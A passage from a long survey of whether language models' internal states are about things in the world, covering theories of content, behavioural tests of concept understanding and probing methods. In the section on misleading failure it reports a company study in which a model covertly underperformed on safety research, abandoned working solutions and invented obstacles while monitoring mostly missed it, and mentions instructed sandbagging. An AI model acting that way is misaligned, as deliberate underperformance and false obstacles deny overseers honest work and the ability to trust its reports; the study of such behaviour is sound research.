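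The second condition is harder, because the distance problem returns, with words in place of the pattern on the retina. The state covaries with dogs only by covaring with words about dogs, and ordinary training rewards the model for predicting the next token, which is a fact about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two arguments that training can nevertheless select for states about dogs. The first concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot:

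1. During fine-tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely.
2. When people prefer true answers, success depends on what the world is like and not only on which words usually go together.
3. The training therefore strengthens internal states that help to produce true answers by carrying information about the world.
4. Those states acquire the function of carrying this information, and they misrepresent the world when they fail to do so.

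Suppose the judges prefer "Chocolate is poisonous to dogs" to "Chocolate is a healthy treat for dogs". A fact about dogs makes the first answer better. If the model later recommends chocolate for dogs, it has made a mistake, just as a heart malfunctions when it fails to pump.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too minor a change to create meaning where there was none, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of success.

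A more troubling problem is that judges can reward only answers they believe. If they all think that a dry nose means a dog is ill, training will favour saying so. The state might then have the function of tracking what people believe about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges' beliefs are mostly true, and that this explains why training produced a useful model. They also think philosophers' traditional worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided, because theories of content should serve scientific explanation. That view may be reasonable for frogs, but it is less satisfactory for language models, because much of the dispute is over whether the state is about dogs or about what people say of them.

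Their second argument, which they put forward more tentatively, is that predicting text can sometimes be enough:

1. There are vastly more ways to describe situations than there are situations to describe.
2. A model with limited capacity can predict descriptions more efficiently by tracking the situations than by memorising the sentences.
3. Training therefore favours states that track the situations, and these states can acquire the function of doing so.

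Their main evidence comes from models trained on the moves of a board game, where strict rules determine which moves can come next. They think this kind of selection probably happens only in limited domains, and writing about dogs follows no such rules. The argument therefore gives the state for dogs much weaker support than fine-tuning does.

### Cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's states to be about things in the world. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, connects the word "dog" with pictures of dogs. They doubt that this gives it states about dogs, because its training rewards only correct matches. SayCan uses a language model to break a request to a robot into simple steps. The language model's training took no account of whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body added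 nothing to what the model's states were about.

This has the odd consequence that a chatbot may refer to dogs after only reading about them, while a system such as CLIP, which has processed thousands of photographs of them, does not. A critic could reply that the caption "a dog" matches a photograph only if the photograph shows a dog, so CLIP's success depends on the world. The case for robots has also become stronger. In a 2026 blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, bodily states and actions together. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the robot achieve something in the world. A robot that had learned to step around sleeping dogs would be a good candidate for having a state about dogs.

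### Structural correspondence

Williams asks whether text-trained models could represent the world as a rat's place cells do, through relations between internal states that match relations between things in the world. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found such a match in 2021, showing that models trained on text arrange colour words internally somewhat as people perceive colours, with similar colours closer together. But Williams, like Shea, also requires that the system use the match and succeed because of it.

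The model must first be sensitive to the relations between its states, and some evidence suggests that models are. Researchers found that adding one particular vector at certain layers could change a model's answer from a country to its capital, such as from "China" to "Beijing" or from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism must be more complicated than simple addition.

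It is harder to show that a match with the world explains the model's success. Writers probably mention dogs with cats more often than with foxes, although dogs are more closely related to foxes. A model's state for dogs might therefore match how often "dog" appears with other words, and match the real relations between animals only as a side effect. To separate these possibilities, Williams proposes adjusting the model's states to fit the real relations more closely, separately adjusting them to fit the statistics of text, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. Capitals would be a useful test, because texts may link Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

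To run this experiment, researchers need to know what counts as helping. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people had heard the news. "Warsaw" would still be the right answer for a model whose task was to predict text, but not for one whose task was to tell the truth. Williams thinks training determines a model's task, as natural selection and learning do for animals. Training on text prediction means a model succeeds when it produces likely continuations, and fine-tuning for truth introduces a different standard.

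In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues altered language models' internal states for cities. Pushing a state away from the city's true coordinates made the model worse at naming the country. Williams argues that this falls short of showing that the models used a map of the world. They had been trained only to predict text, so he thinks the researchers should have measured whether the models still gave likely answers instead of true ones. He adds that they did not compare the effect with that of changing how well the states fit word statistics. Williams concludes that text-trained models could represent the world in this way, but that nobody has yet shown that they do.

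Søgaard (2025) is more confident in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word vectors of two languages without telling the program which words correspond. They have also aligned word vectors with vectors from image models. Søgaard takes this as evidence of a weak kind of reference, to another representation of the world rather than directly to the world. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, linking the vector for "dog" to the vector for a picture of a dog would still leave both ungrounded.

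### Speakers' intentions and chains of use

The candidates for content so far have mostly been internal states, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the sentences that models produce. They extend their argument about the ambiguous word "bat" to every word. A string of letters has no meaning on its own, and different communities can use the same string differently. "Boot", for example, can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada. So even when a word is unambiguous, a speaker's intention has to determine which convention applies, and they deny that models have such intentions.

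On this view, "Dogs are mammals" is not about dogs when a model produces it. It is like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that we can learn truths from a model's output, but they think we do so by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

Their case for denying that models have intentions is weaker than it first appears. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. But as Goldstein and Levinstein describe, the model then repeatedly updates that vector with information from the surrounding text, so "bat" can lead to different internal states after "cricket" and after "cave". This removes one reason for saying that a model cannot have intentions, though it does not prove that it has any.

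Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require conscious intentions either. They take an implicit intention to be a connection between an internal representation and the behaviour it produces. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a fine-tuned model has a state that represents dogs and helps produce the word "dog", which nearly meets this condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still want the model to have implicit beliefs about what its words mean, but much of the disagreement about intentions depends on whether the model's internal states have content.

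Externalists, who hold that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's mind, deny that a word needs such an intention to refer. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine someone who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, and she knows nothing true about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who used it for him. A language model likewise got "dog" from people who used it for dogs, so on this view the model's word refers to dogs too.

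Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word takes an intention to use it as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. But a model that goes on using "dog" much as its training text did has not given the word a new use. Mandelkern and Linzen think the required intention, if any, would have to be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to take part in a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models cannot have it. Even if they are right, this settles only what the word refers to, not the content of the internal state that produces it.

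### Interpreting a model

An interpretationist would ask whether beliefs about dogs best explain the model's behaviour as a whole. A chatbot offers far more behaviour to interpret than a system that produces a single signal. If its advice about feeding a dog, its plan for a dog's journey and its answers about canine diseases all fit together, it is natural to attribute beliefs about dogs to it. But if it says that grapes are safe for dogs whenever the user seems to hope so, we might do better to attribute only a tendency to agree.

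Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent things in the world, because they think models meet conditions drawn from informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, which on most theories also require stable dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive, but the evidence they had in 2024 inconclusive. Many systems now combine a model with memory and tools and take actions on a computer, which gives an interpreter much more purposeful behaviour to explain.

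Rhee's account of reference is broadly similar. Rhee argues that we judge whether other people are talking about Paris by how they use the name, draw distinctions and respond to correction, never by inspecting what they have in mind. Rhee concludes only that models may have a derivative form of reference, which depends on the human practices that shaped their training text.

The obvious objection is that a model learned to imitate people who had beliefs about dogs, so attributing such beliefs to it should help us predict it well whether or not it has any. Davidson's observer of the heat-seeking missile was in a similar position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would agree with an interpretationist about how to read most of a model's sentences. When a model answers a question about flying mammals with the word "bat", they would take the word to mean the animal, because that reading is the most useful.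 They call this a pretence, while someone who follows Dennett may think that having a belief is nothing more than being usefully interpreted in this way.

### The same model, different verdicts

| Theory | What is needed for "dog" to be about dogs | Verdict on a text-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role | Relations to other states like those of the human concept | Yes, for part of the meaning (Piantadosi and Hill) |
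| Information and selection | A state that carries information about dogs and has the function of doing so | Yes, after fine-tuning for truth; sometimes without it (Coelho Mollo and Millière) |
| Structural correspondence | A match with relations in the world that explains the model's success | Possible but not shown (Williams) |
| Chain of use | A history that links the word with dogs | Yes, for the word (Mandelkern and Linzen) |
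| Speaker's intention | An intention that selects one meaning | No (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that beliefs about dogs explain best | Undecided (Goldstein and Levinstein) |

Everyone in the table could accept that a language model learned by predicting text and never saw a dog, that its states for related words are close together, and that changing those states can change what it writes. Søgaard groups the positions by what kind of meaning, if any, each side thinks these facts give the model. Some writers, including Searle and Bender and Koller, find no meaning in a model at all. Others find meaning only in the relations between words. Still others also find reference, which they may trace to the model's internal structure, the history of the words it uses, or the human feedback that turns a model into a chatbot. Søgaard defends a combination in which internal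 structure matters more for words such as "red" and history matters more for names.

A survey by Millière and a colleague (2026) likewise traces disputes about language models to deep philosophical disagreements about language and cognition. Some disputes, however, are factual. Bender and Koller's prediction about the catapult was wrong, and whether a model gives "bat" different internal states in different contexts is a factual question. But two people could agree on the answers to all such questions and still disagree about whether a model's internal state is about dogs, if only one of them thinks content depends on history.

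Søgaard presses this point against those who think that only chatbots refer. A model might already answer so well that fine-tuning leaves all its numbers unchanged. On their view, the fine-tuned copy would refer to dogs and the original would not, although the two were identical. People constantly copy models, so a website might hold thousands of identical files, only some of which meant anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière now also argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough for reference, which softens the contrast between the original and fine-tuned models, but they accept that identical models can differ in content. They say that if a model's random starting numbers happened to match a trained model's exactly, its states would have no content until it received some training of its own.

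Photographs also owe their content to their history. Photographs of identical twins may look exactly alike, yet each shows only the twin who stood in front of the camera. Unlike photographs, models act, but these two would answer every future question in the same way, so knowing which had content would not help us predict what either would do. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that content explains why one model's answers count as successes or mistakes, and how its states arose. Someone who wants content to explain what a model does next has a reason to give more weight to its present structure.

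### Contents that match no human concept

Philosophers developed most of these theories for people and other animals. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that artificial networks may need a substantially different one. A good theory would still have to distinguish content from mere correlation, allow for mistakes, identify which internal states have content and help us predict what happens when we change them. It might also have to cover systems made of several parts. If a language model reads a stored file about dogs and a planning program uses the result, the content might belong to the model, the planner or the whole system.

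They also take seriously the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. Training rewards whatever improves prediction or pleases the judges, and the most useful categories may not be ours, even though people wrote the text. The state in our example might respond to dogs, tame wolves in stories and people described as loyal. An investigator who called it the model's concept of a dog might regard its response to a loyal butler as a mistake, when it might be a correct response to something English has no word for.

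Stich found a similar difficulty with Fido's bone, but for a different reason. Fido knows too little about bones for our word to fit his belief, whereas a model may have been trained on more text about dogs than anyone could read and still sort things into different categories than we do. Its fluent use of the word "dog" would make the difference easy to miss. This possibility also counts against testing whether models have concepts by checking whether they sort things as we do, because a model that failed might be using a category of its own.

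Even a state that was plainly about dogs might, like the frog's state for food, not be a concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not arguing that models understand anything. They think the grounded states of a language model may be like cells in the visual cortex, which represent edges without understanding them.

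## Behavioural tests of whether a model understands a concept, 2020 to 2026

Even if a model has an internal state about dogs, it may not understand what a dog is. Teachers test whether students understand a concept by asking them to define it, give examples and judge new cases, and researchers often test language models the same way. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models, include questions from school and medical exams. A person who does well on such an exam almost certainly understands something. This is less certain for a model, which might reach the right answers in a way no person would.

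### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that converses by looking up its replies. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would type, and records them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

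Block's imagined machine could talk sensibly about dogs or anything else for an hour, but he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever thing it prints. He concludes that sensible conversation is never enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces its replies. The process doesn't have to be like ours. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians who behaved as we do unintelligent just because their minds worked differently.

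Nobody could build this machine. Block supposes that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences and that there are 10^15 meaningful candidates for each, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is attacking a view that defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, and one conceivable exception would refute that definition.

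The size of the machine matters more if we treat conversation as evidence of understanding rather than its definition. No real system can store a reply to everything, so one that copes with a wide range of new questions must be doing something besides looking up answers. Block also describes a more realistic machine, with a limited store of conversations and a set of tricks, such as turning "you" into "I" and repeating a remark as a question. A language model might similarly have memorised some answers and produce others using shortcuts that fail on questions nobody thought to ask.

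### Why a short exam works for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a few questions are usually enough to test a person. There are countless possible ways to misunderstand what a haiku is, but people consistently fall into only a few of them, and a good exam tests for those. For example, someone who thinks the three lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

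The argument uses these definitions:

- X is the set of all pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples.
- An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each piece of text in X that it counts as valid and 0 to each of the others. The correct interpretation is f*.
- F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have.
- A keystone is a smallest set S of questions such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself.
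- A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on a keystone but differs from f* elsewhere. Each piece of text on which they differ is a potemkin, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors to the Russian countryside.

As a small example, suppose that X contains four poems and that there are only three ways in which people misunderstand haiku.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5, about a frog | 5-8-5, about a frog | 4-4-4, about a frog | 5-7-5, about a bus |
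|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person who thinks a haiku must be about nature | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The second and fourth poems form a keystone. Each of the three confused people gets at least one of them wrong, so anyone who gets both right must have the correct interpretation. Neither poem is enough alone, because the person who insists on nature gets the second right and the person who accepts any three lines gets the fourth right. The model gets both right but then accepts the 4-4-4 poem, so that poem is a potemkin.

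The result depends heavily on the list of human misunderstandings. Someone who thought a haiku was any three lines of at most seven syllables each would give the same answers as the model. If even one person thinks this, the two poems are not a keystone, and the model has made an ordinary human mistake. To know that people who answer a set of questions correctly understand the concept, we would have to know every way people misunderstand it.

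### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, since we usually trust that someone who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then counted how often a model misused a concept it had defined correctly.

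| Task | Example | Failures after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Judge whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rate so that guessing would score 1, which gives the published figure of 0.55. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, supplied a line that broke it, and then acknowledged that the words did not rhyme. They think no human would give this combination of answers.

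Another test checked whether the models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. GPT-4o therefore does not seem to have had a strange but stable idea of each concept. This is a problem for the formal definition, which assumes that a model has a single interpretation of a concept that gives one answer for each piece of text.

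The study did not test people on the same tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorise definitions that they can't apply. People can also use a concept perfectly well without being able to define it, as Hampton's subjects did with fruit. The post still expresses doubt that people would fail as often as the models did. However, it halves all three of the models' failure rates, when the study had doubled only the classification rate, so its figures for the other two tasks are too low.

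Some of the tasks required much more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated number and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, those in which no player could do better without another doing worse. A student who understood Pareto optimality might also fail this task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to invent a game, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when inventing examples of psychological biases. When models had to recognise biases in Reddit posts, the correct answer was the one chosen by a majority of three psychologists, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

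The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required correct classifications as well as a definition, but found only modest improvement. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. This standard is demanding, because a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

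Developers have since replaced all these models, so the failure rates don't show how often the models of late 2026 fail. But related problems persisted into 2026. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes models that had learned the field's terms and could detect when a term appeared in the wrong context, but could not reliably judge definitions. They missed gaps in incomplete definitions and rejected some correct ones because of connections they had made up.

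Such failures may show that a model's understanding is uneven rather than absent. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that we usually treat understanding as a single thing that produces several abilities. We expect a person who can explain a disease well, for example, to recognise it and predict its course too. These abilities usually go together in people, but in a language model they may depend on separate mechanisms, some better than others. A good explanation is therefore weaker evidence that the model can do the rest. A wrong answer is also weaker evidence against understanding, because a worse procedure inside the model may have overridden a sound one.

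This seems a fair description of GPT-4o and its rhyme, but it makes the claim that a model understands a concept less informative unless we add which uses of the concept the model has mastered. Success may even depend on how likely the answer is. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure was the same. Reasoning models do much better at such tasks, but the likelihood of the answer still affects them.

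### The letter and the spirit of a rule

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports more favourable results for the concept of a rule. People consider both a rule's wording and its purpose when judging whether someone has broken it. If a restaurant bans dogs because noisy pets disturb customers, a customer with a quiet guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a customer with a squawking parrot does the reverse.

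Models might have encountered published stories like these in training, together with people's judgements of them. The researchers therefore wrote new versions that did not appear online until after the models' training data ended. They gave either the old or the new set to each of 115 people and to repeated runs of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Wording and purpose affected the judgements of people and of every model. People and all four models also gave slightly less weight to wording in the new stories. The researchers had tried to match the two sets and had not expected this difference, so the models can hardly have memorised it.

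Four newer models also responded to both wording and purpose when the researchers rephrased the instructions or reversed the numbers on the answer scale. Most of their average judgements correlated closely with people's (median about 0.91).

Another experiment tested whether a deadline changes models' judgements as it changes people's. People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose than people who must wait 15 seconds. The tested models produced a single token whatever the instructions said about time, so the deadline gave them no less opportunity to compute an answer. Nunes and colleagues argue that a model that had mastered the concept would ignore the deadline, while one that had memorised the human results might reproduce them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their judgements as people do, and the changes in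 four other models matched people's only partly or not at all. The deadline's effects depended much more on the phrasing of the instructions than the effects of the rule's wording and purpose did.

The study makes it unlikely that the models were only repeating judgements of particular stories. But the new stories closely resembled the old ones, with a service dog in place of a guide dog, so they tested transfer to fairly similar cases, as new slides did with the pigeons. The study also did not test whether a model with one ability has related ones, as the potemkin study did. A model that judges violations well might still be unable to invent a rule whose wording defeats its purpose.

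Agreement with people is not enough to show that a model thinks as they do. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call inferring the second from the first the ascription fallacy. They discuss Centaur, a version of Llama trained on over ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but it was trained to do so. They found that language models without this training, given only a description of one of the tasks, sometimes predicted people's choices about as well.

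The models in the rule study had not been trained on people's judgements of the new stories, so their agreement with people is more impressive than Centaur's. It still doesn't show that they reach their judgements by the same process as people. But they may not need the same process to have a concept of a rule, just as Block's Martians could have one however their minds worked.

### Lessons from horses and chimpanzees

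Psychologists who study animals have often mistaken a response to a cue for understanding. The horse Clever Hans answered questions by stamping a hoof, but he was responding to his trainer's breathing. One simple control is to have someone who doesn't know the answers ask the questions. A language model may pick up cues from the phrasing of a question, from a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" or from patterns in the test, so the equivalent control is to change those cues without changing the right answer.

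Voudouris and colleagues give the example of some image-recognition networks that identified objects as accurately as people did, but whose accuracy collapsed when researchers altered the pictures in ways no person could see. The networks had been relying mostly on superficial features such as textures. Researchers could not have discovered this from ordinary photographs, in which objects have their usual textures.

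Attempts to teach apes language offer a further warning. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses them to criticise research on whether AI systems scheme against their users, but the lessons apply equally to research on concepts. Washoe, a chimpanzee whom two American researchers began raising in the 1960s, learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She might have combined two concepts to describe a new kind of animal, or she might have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. We can't tell which from one anecdote without knowing how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, and her observers mostly wrote down the impressive cases.

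The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to teach language to a chimpanzee named Nim, recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was a 16-sign jumble of requests for an orange. Terrace asked whether apes might just be producing signs for things they wanted until someone gave them a treat. Researchers had not ruled this out, partly because they had never specified what would count as language and expected to know it when they saw it. Chater and Heyes made much the same complaint about concepts.

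A researcher who tests whether a model understands a concept should report how often it succeeds, rather than a few striking conversations, and should predict in advance what a model without the concept would do. The prediction is harder. A model that lacked the concept of haiku might accept any short poem as one, so a researcher could test it with short poems that are not haiku. It is less clear what mistakes a model would make if it lacked a concept such as justice.

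It also helps to study how a system gets its results. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. The discount alone would not reveal which method each used. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, looked for such differences in a game where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. To infer the players' strategies, the researchers compared several mathematical models of their successive choices. In one, a player repeats choices that have worked well. In another, which fitted the human choices best, the player also anticipates how the opponent will react to the player's moves. A good fit is not conclusive, since a different process could produce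 the same sequence of moves.

### When failure is misleading

The controls described so far mostly guard against giving a system too much credit. Cherep and colleagues also draw on animal research to argue that failing to find an ability does not prove its absence. A test can hide an ability, as in Voudouris and colleagues' examples of dogs distracted by a container and models handicapped by the way they receive digits. A fair test of a concept should not require an unrelated skill that the system lacks, as a test that involves inventing a table of payoffs might.

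A system may also have an ability and not use it. Block distinguishes the capacity to act intelligently from the disposition to do so, and notes that an intelligent machine might hold back if it believed that acting intelligently was against its interests. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models gave wrong answers about dangerous subjects when researchers instructed them to, but answered correctly under other instructions. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might have concluded that the models did not know the subject.

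*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra did worse at some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as research on making AI more capable. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

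A tester who used only the safety version would have underestimated the model's abilities. The comparison shows that at least some of its failures were not due to a lack of the relevant programming concepts. It also suggests that the model could tell safety research from other research, at least by how the instructions described it. But as with the pigeons' sorting, it remains unclear whether the model had a concept of safety research or was responding to some feature that usually goes with it.

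OpenAI could detect that a model was holding back because it had two versions of each task to compare. If a model did equally badly on both, the comparison would not show whether it lacked the ability or was holding back each time. So failure is evidence that a system lacks a concept only if we have reason to think it was trying and nothing else got in its way. Success is evidence that it has the concept only if we can rule out memorised answers and misleading cues.

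### Proving theorems about prime numbers

Mathematics provides the best behavioural evidence that a model can use a concept. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

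No proof of the Riemann Hypothesis existed, so Claude could not have looked one up. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so the result did not depend on a judge's impression. Levent Alpöge guided the approach and may deserve some of the credit for the ideas, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

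Lean can check the proof, and few people would say that Lean understands prime numbers. Checking requires only verifying that each step follows from earlier ones. To find a proof, a system must choose among a vast number of permissible steps, most of which don't lead to one. This would be very hard without combining the concept of a prime number with many others and drawing long chains of inferences from them. Both are among the abilities that Aguilera requires for having a concept. Someone who agrees with Searle will deny that any program understands what it proves, but on that view no behavioural test could show that a program understands.

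Mathematics also lets a system find its own mistakes, as Allen's conditions require. A model that has called 91 prime can divide it by 7, get 13 and correct itself without a reward or a teacher.

Inference may even be enough to fix what "prime number" is about, as conceptual role theory suggests. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself. We can explain division by multiplication, multiplication by repeated addition, and addition by counting on from one number to the next. So the concept rests on a few principles about counting:

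1. There is a first number, 1.
2. Every number has exactly one next number.
3. No two numbers have the same next number, and 1 is not the next number after any number.
4. If something is true of 1, and is true of the next number whenever it is true of a number, then it is true of every number.

In 1888 the German mathematician Richard Dedekind proved that any two collections that obey these principles have the same structure. If we pair their members in order, first with first, second with second and so on, the primes in one collection pair with the primes in the other.

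The principles do not determine which objects the numerals stand for. Suppose someone uses "1" for the number 2, "2" for 4, "3" for 6 and so on, and uses "times" to mean multiplying two numbers and then halving the result. When this person says "2 times 3 is 6", they are multiplying 4 by 6 and halving the result to get 12, which they call "6". "Prime" then applies to 4, 6, 10, 14 and so on. Every theorem we can prove about primes remains true, so no proof could show that the person was talking about different numbers.

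The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1965 that numbers are not particular objects, because any sequence with the right structure could serve as the numbers. If so, someone whose inferences pick out the structure has picked out everything there is to being a prime number.

Dedekind's result holds only if the fourth principle covers every possible property of numbers. If it covers only the properties that a particular formal language can express, the principles also fit structures that contain extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. We can't tell from a finite record of a model's proofs which version of the principle the model follows. The same is true of a mathematician's proofs, so this gives us no reason to say that the mathematician has the concept and the model does not.

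### Why the same argument fails for dogs

Dogs are not places in a structure, so general statements about them don't determine what the word "dog" refers to. Imagine a distant planet with animals that look and behave like dogs and descend from creatures like our wolves. Every general statement we believe about dogs might be true of them too, but our word "dog" is still about the animals here. Something other than inference from those statements must connect the word with these animals, such as our having seen them or learned the word from people who had.

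We also discover mistakes about dogs differently from mistakes about prime numbers. Calculation can show that 91 isn't prime, but someone who mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk may have consistent beliefs about dogs and will usually need a better look at the animal to discover the mistake. Further reasoning helps only if it brings in new information about what is there.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore strong evidence that Claude can use the concept of a prime number, but it is very little evidence about whether Claude's internal state for dogs is about dogs. A long and faultless conversation about dogs would not settle this either, because a model whose state was about dogs and a model whose state was about what people write about dogs could give the same answers whenever what people write is true.

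## Evidence from inside language models, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can also investigate what a model's state is about by examining the state itself. They record the model's internal activity, change it and run the model again.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the example of a driver to explain why behaviour alone is not enough to show how a task was done. Maha is driving home along her usual route when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she comes home with the children. She may have used a map, tried every road until she found the school, or kept turning right out of habit and happened to get there. If we found a map in her car, and she drove to the wrong street after we altered it, we would have good reason to think she was using it. In language models, researchers use probes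 to look for internal representations, which correspond to the map, and interventions to alter them.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given property off a model's internal activity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a translation program registers which language a text is in. The researcher feeds the program thousands of English and French texts, records its activity at one stage of processing, and trains the probe to predict each text's language from that activity. The researcher then tests whether the probe can identify the language of new texts.

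The simplest probes are linear. They calculate a score, w · x + b, where x is the list of recorded numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score predicts that the property is present. Suppose a probe for whether a text is about dogs used only two recorded numbers, and these were (3, 1) and (4, 2) for two texts about dogs and (1, 3) and (2, 4) for two about cats. With weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0, the dog texts score 2 and the cat texts score −2. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the score measures how far the activity lies along it.

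If a probe succeeds on new inputs, the activity carries information about the property. Yetman measures this as mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. The state in the dusk example fired for 95 of 100 dogs and 10 of 100 foxes. Before we know whether it fired, our uncertainty about whether the animal is a dog is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Afterwards it is about 0.38 bits on average, so the state carries about 0.62 bits of information. Carrying some information in this sense is a much easier standard to meet than Dretske's, which required certainty. But because every animal in the group is either a dog or a fox, the state carries just as much information about whether the animal is a fox, so we can't use mutual information alone to decide whether to call it a dog state or a fox state.

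A very powerful probe can also mislead, because it might compute the property from information that the model never uses in that way. Researchers therefore prefer small probes, and sometimes check whether the same probe can learn meaningless labels, which it could do only by memorising. If a small probe fails, that is weak evidence that the information is missing, because the rest of the model may still be able to extract it.

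### A model trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change many squares, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

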